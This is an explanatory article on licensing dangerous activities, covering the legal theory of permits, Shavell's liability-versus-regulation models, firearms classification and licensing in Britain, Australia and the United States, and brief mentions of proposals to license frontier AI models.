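# Licensing high-risk activities: firearms, medicine, unlicensed practice and advanced AI

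## What a licence is and when potential harm calls for one

A licence is an authority's permission for particular people to do something the law otherwise forbids. It comes with conditions, and the authority can revoke it. States use licences to control dangerous activities such as driving, owning guns, practising medicine, flying aircraft and operating nuclear plants. They usually make a licence harder to get as the potential harm grows. The driver of a petrol tanker, for example, must pass more tests than a car driver.

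Some researchers, legislators and developers fear that the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI, could cause more harm than any company could pay for. So since 2023, some of them have proposed requiring permission before anyone builds or releases such models.

### The parts of a licence

The British driving licence shows how the parts fit together. A general ban forbids anyone to drive on a public road without one. An authority, the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency, lifts the ban for each person who passes an entry test, which consists of an eyesight check, a theory paper and a drive with an examiner. The licence carries conditions, such as wearing glasses or keeping to vehicles below a certain weight. Police officers can stop a driver and ask to see it, which is a limited form of inspection. A court can disqualify a dangerous driver, and the agency can withdraw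 the licence from someone whose health makes driving unsafe. Driving without a licence carries a penalty.

Removing any of its parts turns a licence into something else. If the agency had to accept everyone who applied, it would be keeping a register. If people could lawfully drive without a licence, the licence would be a certificate of competence that a driver could show an insurer. If nobody could withdraw it, passing a test at eighteen would entitle someone to drive for life.

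Legal scholars define licensing in much the same way, but more narrowly. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a permit by six features. A statute delegates the power, an administrative body exercises it, that body has discretion, courts can review its decisions, the decision gives positive permission, and the act would otherwise be illegal. Anything with all six features is a permit, whatever its official name. The definition covers only the granting of permission, so it leaves out inspection, withdrawal and penalties. Any working account of licensing should include them, because people have little reason to apply for a licence if nobody enforces the ban on acting without one.

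Biber and Ruhl are right to distrust names, because the US Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act, defines "license" broadly enough to include certificates, registrations, charters and even memberships. A better way to tell these apart is to ask whether the authority can refuse to issue one and whether acting without it is against the law.

Permits also differ in how closely an agency examines the applicant. Under what Biber and Ruhl call a general permit, the agency approves a whole category of activity in advance, and people in that category may proceed unless the agency withdraws its approval. Sometimes they must also send in a notice of intent. Under a specific permit, the activity stays illegal until the agency has studied the applicant's case, often negotiated terms, and issued an order. The choice between the two depends on the risk of harm and on the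 burden the procedure places on the agency and the applicant. Case-by-case study is worthwhile where the risk is high and adjusting the terms can reduce it, but it mostly adds paperwork where there are many small, similar risks.

Much of the cost of a permit is fixed, so it weighs most on small firms, and Biber and Ruhl note that permit holders find renewal far easier than newcomers find a first application. They still see some use in this barrier, since only people who expect a good return will bother to apply. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, disagreed. If the purpose is to charge people for the risk they put on others, the reviewer argued, the charge should depend on the size of that risk and not on the applicant's profit. It should also be a tax, because a tax transfers money while form-filling uses it up. The reviewer called this a nit, but it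 is a bigger problem for anyone who defends a licence by pointing to how burdensome it is, because the burden is useful only if it screens out danger.

### The ladder of strictness

Licensing is a fairly strict form of legal control. Such controls range from rules that impose no requirements until harm occurs to rules that allow no exceptions.

| Rung | What the law demands | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
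| Liability after harm | Nothing beforehand, but whoever causes the harm may have to pay for it | A householder fells a tree onto a neighbour's garage |
| Disclosure | Sellers must tell buyers about a danger | The allergen list on a packet of biscuits |
| Registration | People must tell an authority who they are and what they do, and it has no power to refuse them | A new café in England registers with the local council |
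| Certification | People may work without the mark of competence, but may not falsely claim it | An American doctor's board certification in a speciality |
| Licence | People need permission first, and the authority may refuse or withdraw it | A driving licence |
| Approval regulation | Nobody may sell a product until a regulator has judged test results on it | A new prescription medicine |
| Prohibition | Nobody can get permission | The sale of lawn darts in the United States |

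The order is rough. Whether registration or certification is stricter is debatable, because registration binds everyone in a trade while certification binds only those who want the mark. Certification also need not come from the state. Richard Posner's *Regulation (Agencies) vs. Litigation (Courts)* treats the board certification of physicians as self-regulation by the profession, midway between the market and public control. Approval regulation differs from a licence more in what the regulator examines, which is test results on a product, than in how closely.

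The ladder also leaves out the most common control, the general standard. A speed limit, for example, applies to every driver without requiring anyone to seek approval first. Anthony Ogus's textbook *Regulation* covers standards and prior approval in separate chapters. The distinction matters because a case for setting safety rules in advance does not by itself justify requiring people to apply for permission.

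In practice, several kinds of control apply at once. A prescription medicine needs regulatory approval, it comes with a leaflet that discloses its side effects, a licensed professional has to prescribe it, and the manufacturer may still be sued if it injures someone.

### Person, object, act and place

A licence can apply to a person, an object, an act or a place. For a fireworks display, an authority can license the pyrotechnician, approve the type of rocket, permit a single display on a particular evening and license the warehouse that stores the rockets.

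Each of the four types catches a danger that the others miss. Licensing a person lets the authority check skill and character, and the licence follows its holder from job to job, but the authority still doesn't know what the holder will do on a given day. Approving an object deals with faults in its design but not with who ends up holding it. A permit for a single act is the most exact of the four and also the most expensive, since someone must examine every act. Licensing a place makes inspection easier because the place doesn't move. An inspector can visit a warehouse without warning, which is much harder to do with a travelling pyrotechnician or a rocket that someone has already sold.

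What a licence covers should depend on where the danger comes from. The state can concentrate on competence if almost any competent person can use the object safely. But training owners will not help much if the object is dangerous in nearly anyone's hands, so the state then has to control the object itself.

### Control before harm, or payment after it

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the best-known answer to why people should need permission in advance when courts can make them pay for the damage they do. His *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares liability with regulation on four counts: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each method costs to run.

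The reasoning is easiest to follow in the formal model that he published alongside it, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. Someone spends an amount *x* on precautions. The chance of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *h*. Society does best when the total of precaution and expected harm is as small as possible:

*x + p(x) · h*

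An injurer who faces only liability adds up a different bill. With assets of *y* he cannot pay more than *y*, and if victims sue only some of the time, with probability *q*, he expects to pay less still. He therefore minimises

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

where min(*h*, *y*) means the smaller of the two. The two bills match when suit is certain and the assets cover the harm. Otherwise the injurer takes too little care.

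Suppose a plant has a 1% chance of causing 1 billion in harm, an expected loss of 10 million. A precaution that removes the risk for 3 million is clearly worth buying. But the firm that runs the plant has assets of 100 million and cannot lose more than that. Even if victims were certain to sue, its expected liability would be 1% of 100 million, or 1 million. The firm therefore saves 2 million by skipping the precaution, while others bear most of the risk. It would need assets of 300 million to break even on the precaution, or 600 million if victims sued only half the time.

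This result bothers both lawyers and economists because once the possible damage exceeds the firm's assets, further damage has no effect on its incentive to spend on safety. The firm in the example would spend exactly as much if the accident could cause 100 billion in damage.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that if injurers escape suit half the time, courts can restore the incentive to take care by doubling the damages. Doubling them achieves nothing if the firm already cannot pay. Some escapes are also hard for any court to correct, because a cancer may appear decades after the exposure, or the harm may be spread so thinly that no single victim finds it worth suing.

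Either liability or regulation can work better, depending on who knows more about the risk. In the basic version of Shavell's model, each party knows how much harm it might do and the regulator knows only the average, so the regulator has to set one standard for all. Low-risk parties then take too much care and high-risk parties too little. In an extension, the regulator knows something the parties do not, for instance because the evidence is too technical to pass on easily. If the parties underestimate the danger, a rule can make them take more care, but liability will not, since people guard only against risks they believe in.

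The same 2008 survey describes another weakness in negligence, the usual form of liability. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if he was careless. Someone who takes proper care each time therefore pays nothing, however often he does the risky thing, and so he does it too much. Courts rarely ask whether the activity should have gone ahead on that scale, and Shavell lists research and development among the kinds of behaviour that fit badly into a negligence standard. A licensing authority can directly consider whether an activity should go ahead and on what scale.

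### When liability does better

None of this makes control before harm the default choice. In the earlier example of the tree and the garage, which comes from Shavell, the householder knows the tree, the slope and the wind far better than any official could. He can probably pay for a garage, and it will be obvious that he is responsible for the damage. A tree-felling authority would add expense but very little safety.

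Liability also costs less to administer in one respect, because courts get involved only after something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to check careful and careless people alike. But lawsuits are expensive, which reduces this advantage. Shavell's survey cites estimates that their administrative costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

Liability can work better than regulation even when some parties can't pay for all the harm they cause and some are never sued. In Shavell's numerical illustration, the parties' accidents would cost anything from $10,000 to $100,000. Liability beat the best uniform standard when assets were $80,000 and the chance of suit was 90%, and again at $70,000 and 65%. The standard did better only at $60,000 and 50%. These figures depend on an accident function he chose for the illustration, so they don't set a threshold for real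 industries. They do show that an imperfect court system doesn't by itself justify a regulator.

In the model, it is often best to combine regulation with liability. The regulator sets a fairly low minimum standard, and the threat of a lawsuit leads the riskier parties to exceed it. In the $80,000 case, adding liability lowers the ideal standard from about $86 of precaution per party to $70. But when assets or the chance of a lawsuit are low enough, liability adds no precaution beyond what the rule requires.

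This argument goes only part of the way towards justifying licences. Shavell's regulator sets a safety standard that parties must meet before they may act, which resembles a licence but involves no assessment of individual applicants. His survey also lists other ways to deal with injurers who cannot pay, including minimum asset requirements, criminal liability, and holding a solvent party liable for an insolvent one. In the worked example, requiring the plant's operator to hold at least 300 million in assets would be enough, without any safety inspectors. That rule would fail if the firm misjudged the risk or if victims could not trace the harm. The case for a licence is strongest where those failures occur together and an examiner can tell safe applicants from dangerous ones.

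### The two errors

Every licensing authority sometimes refuses applicants who would have done no harm and admits others who go on to do a great deal. With a given test, it can make fewer errors of one kind only by making more of the other. For example, a stricter pass mark on a driving test keeps out more bad drivers but also more good ones.

The pass mark should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *B* be the benefit lost when the authority turns away a safe applicant, *H* the net harm when it admits a dangerous one, and *r* the probability that the applicant is dangerous. Admission makes sense when (1 − *r*) · *B* is larger than *r* · *H*, or equivalently when *r* is below *B* / (*B* + *H*).

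If *B* is 1 million and a dangerous applicant would do 9 million in harm, the authority should refuse anyone whose risk is above 10%. If the harm is 999 million, the cut-off falls to 0.1%. An applicant with a 2% chance of being dangerous would pass in the first case but be twenty times over the limit in the second. The stricter limit is uncomfortable because 999 out of every thousand people right at it would have been harmless. But greater potential harm makes it reasonable to refuse many safe applicants to stop one dangerous one.

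A better test eases the trade-off because it can reduce both errors, though somebody has to pay for it. Inspection and withdrawal also help, but only if the harm happens gradually. When a driver accumulates speeding convictions, for example, the authority has time to correct its mistake by withdrawing the licence. If the first accident does all the damage, withdrawal comes too late, and preventing harm depends almost entirely on the entry test.

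Officials may also refuse licences more often than this arithmetic warrants. Licensing someone dangerous leads to victims and probably an inquiry, while refusing someone safe harms an applicant few people have heard of and customers who never learn what they missed. Existing licence holders are unlikely to complain on the applicant's behalf, because the refusal protects them from competition.

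## How firearms law sorts weapons into classes

Firearms laws sort weapons into classes, or tiers, and set requirements for each that determine how strictly an applicant is examined. Nobody can measure in advance how much harm a gun will do, so legislators sort by features that an inspector can check, such as the length of the barrel or the way the gun reloads. Great Britain, Australia and the United States use many of the same features but regulate common weapons differently. An ordinary pistol requires a minister's authority in Britain but no federal owner's licence in the United States.

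### Three systems

Great Britain's Firearms Act 1968 has three main classes, known by their section numbers. Section 2 has the lightest controls and covers ordinary shotguns. According to the British government's *Guide on Firearms Licensing Law* (2026), a shotgun qualifies if it has a smooth bore no more than 2 inches wide, a barrel at least 24 inches long, and either no magazine or a fixed one that holds at most two cartridges. Revolvers don't qualify. A shotgun with a bigger magazine falls under section 1, which also covers bolt-action rifles. A pump-action or self-loading shotgun with a barrel under 24 inches falls under section 5.

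The police issue certificates for sections 1 and 2. An applicant for a rifle must show a good reason to have it, whereas to refuse a shotgun on this ground, the police must show that the applicant has no good reason. Section 5 lists the "prohibited weapons", which include machine guns, most handguns and most self-loading rifles. It is a very strict licensing scheme rather than a complete ban. The Home Office or the Scottish government can authorise someone to possess these weapons, but normally does so only for people with a commercial need.

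Australia's classes date from 1996, when a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. The federal, state and territory governments responded with the National Firearms Agreement, a set of minimum rules for each state to write into its own law. Categories A to D cover long guns in rising order of strictness, and category H covers handguns. Every owner needs a genuine reason to have a gun. *Genuine Reason for Owning, Possessing or Using a Firearm* (Australasian Police Ministers' Council, 1996) also requires applicants for any category except A to show a genuine need for that type of weapon. The revised *National Firearms Agreement* (Council of Australian Governments, 2017) keeps this rule. For example, a farmer who wants a category C rifle has to show that a category A or B gun would not do the job.

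US federal law sorts firearms into one large class and one small one. The Gun Control Act 1968 covers nearly all pistols, rifles and shotguns. It requires dealers, not owners, to hold a licence, and dealers must run a background check on each buyer. Many states add their own rules. The National Firearms Act 1934 covers a short list of weapons that owners must register with the federal government, including machine guns, silencers and short-barrelled rifles and shotguns. In 1986 Congress closed the machine-gun registry to new civilian weapons, so private owners can hold only those lawfully in circulation before 19 May that year.

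| Class | Typical weapon | What is required |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, section 2 | Double-barrelled shotgun | Shotgun certificate from the police |
| Britain, section 1 | Bolt-action rifle | Firearm certificate from the police, with a good reason |
| Britain, section 5 | Machine gun, most handguns | Written authority from the Home Office or Scottish government |
| Australia, A | Air rifle, double-barrelled shotgun | Licence, with a genuine reason |
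| Australia, B | Bolt-action hunting rifle | The same, plus a genuine need for this type |
| Australia, C | Pump-action shotgun holding up to five rounds | Mainly farmers for whom A and B will not do |
| Australia, D | Self-loading centrefire rifle | Official use and a few occupations, such as pest control |
| Australia, H | Handgun | Mainly security workers and members of approved shooting clubs |
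| US, Gun Control Act | Pistol, hunting rifle, most self-loading rifles | No federal owner's licence; licensed dealers check buyers |
| US, National Firearms Act | Silencer, short-barrelled rifle | Federal approval and registration; no tax since January 2026 |
| US, National Firearms Act | Machine gun | Federal approval, registration and a $200 tax; no new civilian weapons |

Congress set the tax in the last two rows at $200 in 1934, when that was large enough to deter buyers, and never raised it. From 1 January 2026, Congress cut it to zero for everything in the class except machine guns and destructive devices such as grenades. PolicyRisk's *Lower Taxes on NFA Firearms*, a summary of the new rule, reports that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which runs the registry, expected about 888,000 untaxed applications in the first year and about 1.5 million in the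 tenth.

The tax cut also weakened the legal basis for registration. Congress had passed the 1934 Act under its power to tax, and the register helped it collect the tax. According to NRA-ILA's *Grassroots Alert* (2026), Judge Wesley Hendrix, a federal judge in Texas, held on 5 August 2026 that without the tax Congress lacked the authority to require registration and approval for silencers and short-barrelled guns. NRA-ILA is the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, which supported one of the plaintiffs. The matter is not settled. OPB reported in *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision* (2026) that the Justice Department was still assessing the ruling and had defended the Act in two other cases, while the ATF went on processing forms.

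### The features that stand in for harm

Firearms laws separate weapons into classes mainly by rate of fire. Section 5 of Britain's Firearms Act 1968 covers any gun that can fire two or more shots without repeated pressure on the trigger. It also covers self-loading rifles, which reload themselves but need a separate trigger pull for each shot, except for .22 rim-fire models. Australia puts most self-loading long guns in categories C or D. Machine guns are the only guns that US federal law takes out of the ordinary class because of their rate of fire.

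Firearms law singles out fast-firing guns because they let one person shoot many others before anyone can intervene. Rate of fire matters in a mass shooting, but much less when someone kills a partner at close range, and hardly at all in a suicide.

These laws all classify guns by mechanism rather than by rounds per minute, which would vary with the shooter's skill. A gun with a different mechanism can therefore avoid a restriction even if it fires nearly as fast. Australia's 1996 categories restricted self-loading and pump-action shotguns but not lever-action ones. After a dispute over imports of a seven-shot lever-action model, governments agreed in 2017 to move lever-action shotguns into category B or D, depending on magazine size.

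Straight-pull rifles were the next gap in the law. The shooter works the bolt by hand but does not have to turn it, which saves time on every shot. Outlook India's *Australian PM Albanese Announces November Start For Major Gun Buyback Scheme* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the attackers who killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025 used a straight-pull rifle and shotguns. The alleged gunmen had obtained their weapons legally. Ten days after the attack, New South Wales passed a law that will put straight-pull guns in category C.

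Britain dealt with a related design, the lever-release rifle, by banning rifles that use gas from the shot, or a spring loaded by that gas, to extract the empty cartridge case. The ban came fully into force in July 2021. It does not cover straight-pull rifles worked entirely by hand, so a British owner can hold one on an ordinary firearm certificate, whereas New South Wales has decided to class them with self-loaders.

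Concealability is the second main test. Britain bans firearms with a barrel under 30 centimetres or an overall length under 60, with exceptions that include muzzle-loaders. Parliament passed this rule after a man killed sixteen children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane in 1996. Although people call it the handgun ban, the *Guide on Firearms Licensing Law* notes that it covers only small firearms. A revolver with an unusually long barrel can exceed both limits, and its owner may then hold it on a firearm certificate. Australia avoids this problem by putting all handguns in category H. Within that category, a sport shooter's self-loading pistol must have a barrel of at least 120 millimetres unless its maker designed or adapted it for target competition.

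Calibre, roughly the width of the bullet, is a weaker guide to a weapon's power. Australian sport shooters may generally use handguns only up to .38 inch, or up to .45 for two competitions. But many military-style rifles fire a bullet about as wide as a .22 rim-fire, with several times the energy. British law therefore exempts rifles that fire .22 rim-fire cartridges, which are low-powered, rather than all rifles of that calibre. Even these rifles are lethal. In Cumbria in 2010, Derrick Bird killed twelve people with a double-barrelled shotgun and a .22 rifle.

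Magazine limits restrict how many shots someone can fire without reloading. Owners can alter magazines, so the British guidance says a wooden or plastic plug is unlikely to be enough to bring a large magazine within the two-cartridge limit. Drafting mistakes can also cause problems. The WA Government's *Firearm Categories* says that an error about magazine capacity in Western Australia's 2024 regulations would have prohibited some category A and B rifles. The state corrected the error before the rules took effect.

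A numerical limit can also be hard to apply to a real object. In England and Wales, an air rifle needs a certificate if its muzzle energy exceeds 12 foot-pounds. Police guidance warns that guns of the same model can differ in power, so one may need a certificate while another from the same shop does not. AI rules that use training compute as a threshold have a similar problem, because regulators can count compute but it is an imperfect measure of potential harm.

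### The American handgun

Gun murders in the United States track concealability much more closely than the other features used to classify weapons. The FBI's homicide tables for 2019 list 6,368 murders with handguns, 364 with rifles and 200 with shotguns. Police did not state the type of gun in another 3,281 cases, but handguns accounted for more than nine in ten of the murders where they did. A handgun is easy to hide and to keep within reach during an argument or a robbery, and most murders don't require a large magazine or a high rate of fire.

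Federal law puts handguns in the ordinary class, though it treats them a little more strictly than rifles. For example, it sets a higher minimum age for buying one from a dealer. But someone who cuts a rifle's barrel down to 15 inches needs federal approval under the National Firearms Act of 1934, while the buyer of a pistol with a 4-inch barrel does not.

The bill that became the National Firearms Act originally covered pistols and revolvers. The rule on short-barrelled guns made sense in that version, since without it people could have shortened a rifle to get round the handgun controls. Congress then took handguns out of the bill but kept the rule on short-barrelled guns.

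The death figures alone don't prove that the classes are wrong, because deaths depend on how many guns of each type people own, who owns them, and what controls already apply. Murders with lawfully registered machine guns are extremely rare, which could mean either that machine guns are in too strict a class or, equally, that the strict controls work. Deaths per gun would be a better measure, but the United States has no national register of ordinary guns from which to count them.

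Suicides made up about 27,300 of the roughly 46,700 US gun deaths in 2023, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Sorting weapons by firepower does almost nothing to prevent them, because a single-shot rifle from Australia's least restricted category can kill its owner as surely as a machine gun. Keeping all guns away from someone in crisis matters far more.

The value people place on having a dangerous object is also a principled reason to put it in a light class. Australia and the United States start from opposite positions on this. The Australian agreement says that personal protection is not a genuine reason to own a gun. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects keeping a handgun at home for self-defence. It struck down Washington's handgun ban partly because handguns are the weapon Americans most often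 choose for that purpose. The popularity that counted in handguns' favour also helps explain why they kill so many people.

### When a definition meets a new device

In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) the Supreme Court considered whether a bump stock turns a rifle into a machine gun. A bump stock replaces the part of a self-loading rifle that rests against the shoulder. It lets the recoil slide the gun back and forth, so the trigger repeatedly strikes the shooter's finger and the rifle fires almost as fast as an automatic weapon. In 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas killed 60 people using rifles fitted with bump stocks. The ATF had previously told makers that such devices were not machine guns, but in 2018 it reversed its position and banned them.

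The statute defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". Six justices read this as a description of the gun's mechanism. They reasoned that the trigger of a rifle with a bump stock still has to reset and release again for every shot, so each shot needs its own function of the trigger. They added that the gun does not fire automatically either, because the shooter has to keep pushing it forward. The three dissenting justices focused on the shooter, who pulls the trigger once and keeps up the pressure while the shots continue. They argued that Congress cared about this effect and that the majority's reading would let makers evade the law with a small design change.

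The statute's words fit both readings reasonably well, whether applied to the trigger's movement or the shooter's. Legislators in 1934 did not need to choose between them because the two movements went together in the machine guns they knew, but the bump stock separated them. The decision concerned only the statute's meaning, so Congress could still ban bump stocks explicitly.

Britain did so. It had already changed its definition of an automatic weapon once. The original wording, reproduced in vLex's *Firearms Act 1968* (1968), described a gun that keeps firing until the shooter releases the trigger or the magazine runs out. Read literally, that excludes a gun that fires a burst of three and stops. Parliament replaced it in 1988 with the current test of two or more shots without repeated pressure on the trigger. Bump stocks raised a doubt under that test too, because they work by producing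 repeated pressure. The Offensive Weapons Act 2019 therefore separately banned devices that use recoil "to generate repeated pressure on the trigger", so a British court has no need to repeat the argument in *Cargill*.

The second American case, *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), concerned when a kit of parts counts as a firearm. Companies were selling kits without serial numbers or background checks, and buyers could finish the guns at home. Police sent about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 the ATF issued a rule that treated some kits and unfinished frames as firearms.

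The Gun Control Act covers any weapon that will fire, "is designed to" fire or "may readily be converted" to do so, and also the frame or receiver, the main body that holds the working parts. The Court voted seven to two to uphold the rule against a challenge to the whole rule. Justice Gorsuch noted for the majority that people often name an unfinished thing after what it will become, such as calling a flat-pack kit a table. The statute also counts a starter gun as a weapon, although it needs work before it can fire a bullet. The Court found that at least some kits were close enough to finished pistols to qualify. It did not say how much work would put a kit outside the definition, so sellers and the ATF can still argue about less complete products.

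A British rule for imitation guns gives "readily" a more precise meaning. An imitation counts as readily convertible if someone with no special gun-making skill could convert it using tools people commonly have for work on their own homes. Courts can still disagree about which tools qualify, but they have a test to apply. Britain also treats several main components, including barrels and bolts, as firearms in their own right, whereas ordinary US law concentrates on the frame or receiver.

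Guns made on a 3D printer already fit the British definition, which depends on what an object can do, not on who made it or from what. Enforcement is harder because licences for objects usually work through makers and dealers, and a printed gun may pass through neither. Legislators have responded by controlling the instructions for making these guns. The UK's Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025 includes an offence of possessing or supplying templates for printed firearms. In Australia, National Cabinet (2026), a meeting of the country's heads of government, agreed to prohibit making printed guns and possessing or distributing material for making them. This extends firearms law to information, which inspectors cannot count because people can copy it at no cost.

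Statutes fall behind some designs, so several places let officials reclassify a weapon without a new Act. Northern Territory Police's *Firearms Categories* lists one model of pump-action rifle that the commissioner placed in category D by declaration. A bill in Victoria would let the chief commissioner of police temporarily reclassify most guns, according to the parliamentary briefing *Firearms Amendment Bill 2026* (Tonkin 2026). The British minister's power is narrower because it requires Parliament's approval and, apart from air weapons, covers only guns that were not on sale in substantial numbers before 1988. Such limits slow the response, but they protect owners from losing a lawful possession because one official has changed his mind. The ATF tried to reclassify bump stocks by reinterpreting an old statute, but it lost in court because Congress had not given it the power to change the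 definition.

### What happens to existing owners

When a government tightens the rules on a class of weapons, some people already own those weapons. The easiest solution is grandfathering, which lets existing owners keep their weapons but closes the class to new owners. The effect of the exemption depends heavily on whether it attaches to the person or to the gun.

When Britain banned air weapons that use self-contained gas cartridges in 2004, people who already had one could keep it on a firearm certificate but could not sell it or pass it on to another certificate holder. Australia made a similar exception for clay-target shooters who were registered with the national association on 15 November 1996 and already had a self-loading or pump-action shotgun. These exemptions end as the holders die or give up their guns. In the United States, the exemption for machine guns stays with the gun,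 so owners can sell to other approved buyers. The closed registry fixed the supply while demand continued, and these guns now often sell for tens of thousands of dollars, which benefits existing owners even though the rule was meant to restrict their weapons.

Grandfathering leaves the dangerous objects in place, possibly for decades. A government that wants them gone sooner can order owners to surrender them, with or without payment. The ATF's bump-stock rule gave owners 90 days to destroy or hand in their devices and offered no compensation. Michael Cargill, a Texas gun-shop owner, surrendered two and sued, and his case reached the Supreme Court. Britain paid owners for the handguns it banned in 1997 and collected about 162,000. Australia's buyback after Port Arthur removed more than 700,000 guns.

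New South Wales began another buyback in November 2026, covering guns affected by the new categories and by new limits on how many guns a person may own. *NSW First to Get National Gun Buyback Underway*, from the federal minister Tony Burke, gives the state's estimate that the changes affect up to 274,000 guns, about 24% of those registered there, and about 50,000 licence holders. At the scheme's flat rates of A$450 to A$1,000, buying all of them would cost between A$123 million and A$274 million. The federal government pays half, but Victoria wanted it to pay for everything and declined to join, according to Tonkin. Queensland and the Northern Territory also stayed out. Western Australia had already run its own scheme, which took in 83,764 guns.

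Flat rates keep a buyback simple, but they first attract guns worth less than the rate. The NSW Government's *National Gun Buyback Scheme in NSW* sets the payment for a centrefire rifle at A$1,000, whatever its condition. From early 2027 owners can pay for an individual valuation, but only if the gun is worth at least A$3,000. Someone whose rifle is worth A$2,500 would therefore lose A$1,500 by surrendering it, while the owner of a worn-out rifle would make a profit. The Tasmanian Government (2026) proposed in February to pay one and a half times the value of reclassified guns, which would encourage surrender but cost more.

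Reclassification also causes trouble when state and federal rules change at different times. By mid-November New South Wales had opened the buyback but had not brought the new categories into force. UA.News' *Gun buyback begins in New South Wales*, relaying ABC News, reported that existing owners did not yet have to surrender anything. The Australian Border Force's *Firearm categories*, which covers federal import rules, already excludes straight-pull guns from categories A and B, so an importer faced the stricter class while an owner in Sydney still had the lighter one. *Millions in Firearms Stock Stranded as Buyback Momentum Continues to Stall*, from the shooters' association SSAA, cited a report in *The Australian* that tens of thousands of guns and related products were stuck at ports after the reclassification. The association opposes much of the reform, but its complaint is about a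 real gap in schemes that compensate only licensed owners. Tasmania's proposal also included payment for dealers' stock.

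## How a person gains, keeps and loses a firearm licence

A weapon's class determines how closely the authorities examine the person who wants it. In England and Wales, each of the 43 police forces decides applications from people who live in its area. It must take account of the Home Office's statutory guidance, *Firearms licensing* (2025), and needs clear reasons to depart from it. The same checks apply to shotgun certificates and to firearm certificates, which cover rifles and other section 1 weapons.

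### From application to certificate

Suppose a woman in Norfolk wants a bolt-action rifle to control deer. She needs a good reason for having that gun and its ammunition, so she might show the police a landowner's permission to shoot on suitable land. She also names two referees who have known her for at least two years and aren't relatives, police employees or gun dealers. Before granting a first certificate, the police must speak to both, and they ask what she is like and whether she would be safe with a gun. *New Home Office Firearms Licensing Guidance*, by the law firm Weightmans, says shotgun applicants needed only one referee until August 2025.

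Her doctor fills in a form based on her full medical history. The form covers conditions such as depression, suicidal thoughts, dementia, psychotic illness and alcohol abuse, none of which automatically disqualifies her. The doctor reports the facts but does not recommend a decision. The police alone decide, and they must refuse her a licence if the form never arrives.

The police then search criminal, intelligence and counter-terrorism records, and look for any application the applicant has made in the past ten years. By law, anyone sentenced to three years or more in prison is banned for life, and a sentence of between three months and three years brings a ban that usually lasts until five years after release. For everyone else, the police can weigh evidence that would never support a conviction, including arrests without charge and acquittals. They normally ask whether an allegation is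 more likely than not to be true, but one that falls short of that standard still counts if it raises enough concern. Evidence of domestic abuse or other violence leads to refusal unless the applicant can show exceptional circumstances, such as a long record of changed behaviour.

An officer always visits a first-time applicant at home to interview her and inspect the place where she will lock up the rifle. The officer also normally interviews her partner and anyone else in the household separately. The police must consider a partner's request to refuse the certificate, but they do not have to agree to it. They can also refuse a careful applicant because of someone else in the house, such as a violent son with access to the key.

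Under the Firearms Act, a certificate "shall be granted" if the chief officer is satisfied that the applicant is fit to have a rifle, has a good reason for having it and would not endanger the public. The police can attach conditions, which always include secure storage.

The procedure doesn't test whether the applicant can shoot. British law doesn't require a safety course, and it sets no minimum age for a shotgun certificate. The youngest holder in March 2025 was seven. A driving licence depends mainly on skill, but most drivers who cause harm do so by accident. With firearms, the police are mainly looking for people who might use a gun deliberately against themselves or others, and better marksmanship would only make such people more dangerous.

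### Five years with a certificate

A certificate lasts five years, during which the police are supposed to keep checking on the holder. Either other police units must report new incidents to the licensing department, or the department must regularly search databases for them. The holder's doctor puts a marker on the medical record as a reminder to consider telling the police if a relevant condition appears or worsens. But doctors have no duty to monitor these patients, so the marker helps only if the patient seeks treatment. Officers can visit unannounced only when specific intelligence suggests a threat.

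Renewal repeats the background and medical checks. The holder names referees again, and the police should ask why if she has changed them. A second home visit is optional. If she applies at least eight weeks before her certificate expires and the police have not decided by the expiry date, the law extends the certificate by up to eight weeks. After that she cannot legally keep the rifle without a temporary permit, even though the delay is not her fault.

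The police can revoke a certificate when they believe the holder has become a danger. Seizing the guns is harder, because unless there is an immediate threat to life, the police need the holder's cooperation or a magistrate's warrant. A holder who loses a certificate can appeal to the Crown Court, which hears the case afresh rather than only checking whether the police acted reasonably. In rare cases the court may consider intelligence that the holder is not allowed to see.

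The Home Office's *Firearm and shotgun certificates, April 2024 to March 2025* (2025) shows how often the police turn people down.

| Year to March 2025, England and Wales | Firearm certificates | Shotgun certificates |
|---|---|---|
| On issue at the end of the year | 145,306 | 482,612 |
| New applications refused | 334 (5%) | 1,073 (7%) |
| Certificates revoked | 542 | 1,476 |

Fewer than four in every thousand certificates were revoked, although the number of revocations was close to record highs. A low refusal rate doesn't prove that the checks are weak, because people who expect to fail may never apply.

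By March 2026 there were 140,257 firearm and 457,340 shotgun certificates, according to *Home Office figures show need for firearms licensing reform*, by the shooting association BASC. *New FAC SGC statistics*, a forum post that reproduces part of the government's release, puts the number of holders at 470,785, down about 26,000 in a year. Only about 3,400 certificates were refused or revoked the year before, so refusals and revocations probably explain little of the fall. A third of holders are 65 or older, and many may be giving up the sport, though long waits could also deter newcomers. BASC blames the decline on a "postcode lottery" between police forces and wants a single national authority.

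### Reasons in Australia, permits in America

The British Act leaves "good reason" undefined, but Australia's National Firearms Agreement of 1996 lists what counts as a "genuine reason", including target shooting, hunting, farming, certain jobs and collecting. Each reason requires its own proof, such as membership of an approved club for target shooters or a landowner's permission for hunters. First-time applicants also take a safety course. The agreement required a separate permit for each gun, with a wait of at least 28 days.

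A list of accepted reasons for owning a gun makes decisions more consistent, but applicants can also learn from it which reasons to give. Someone who intends to misuse a gun can easily join a shooting club. Requiring a reason works better for limiting how many people have guns, and which kinds, than for identifying dangerous applicants.

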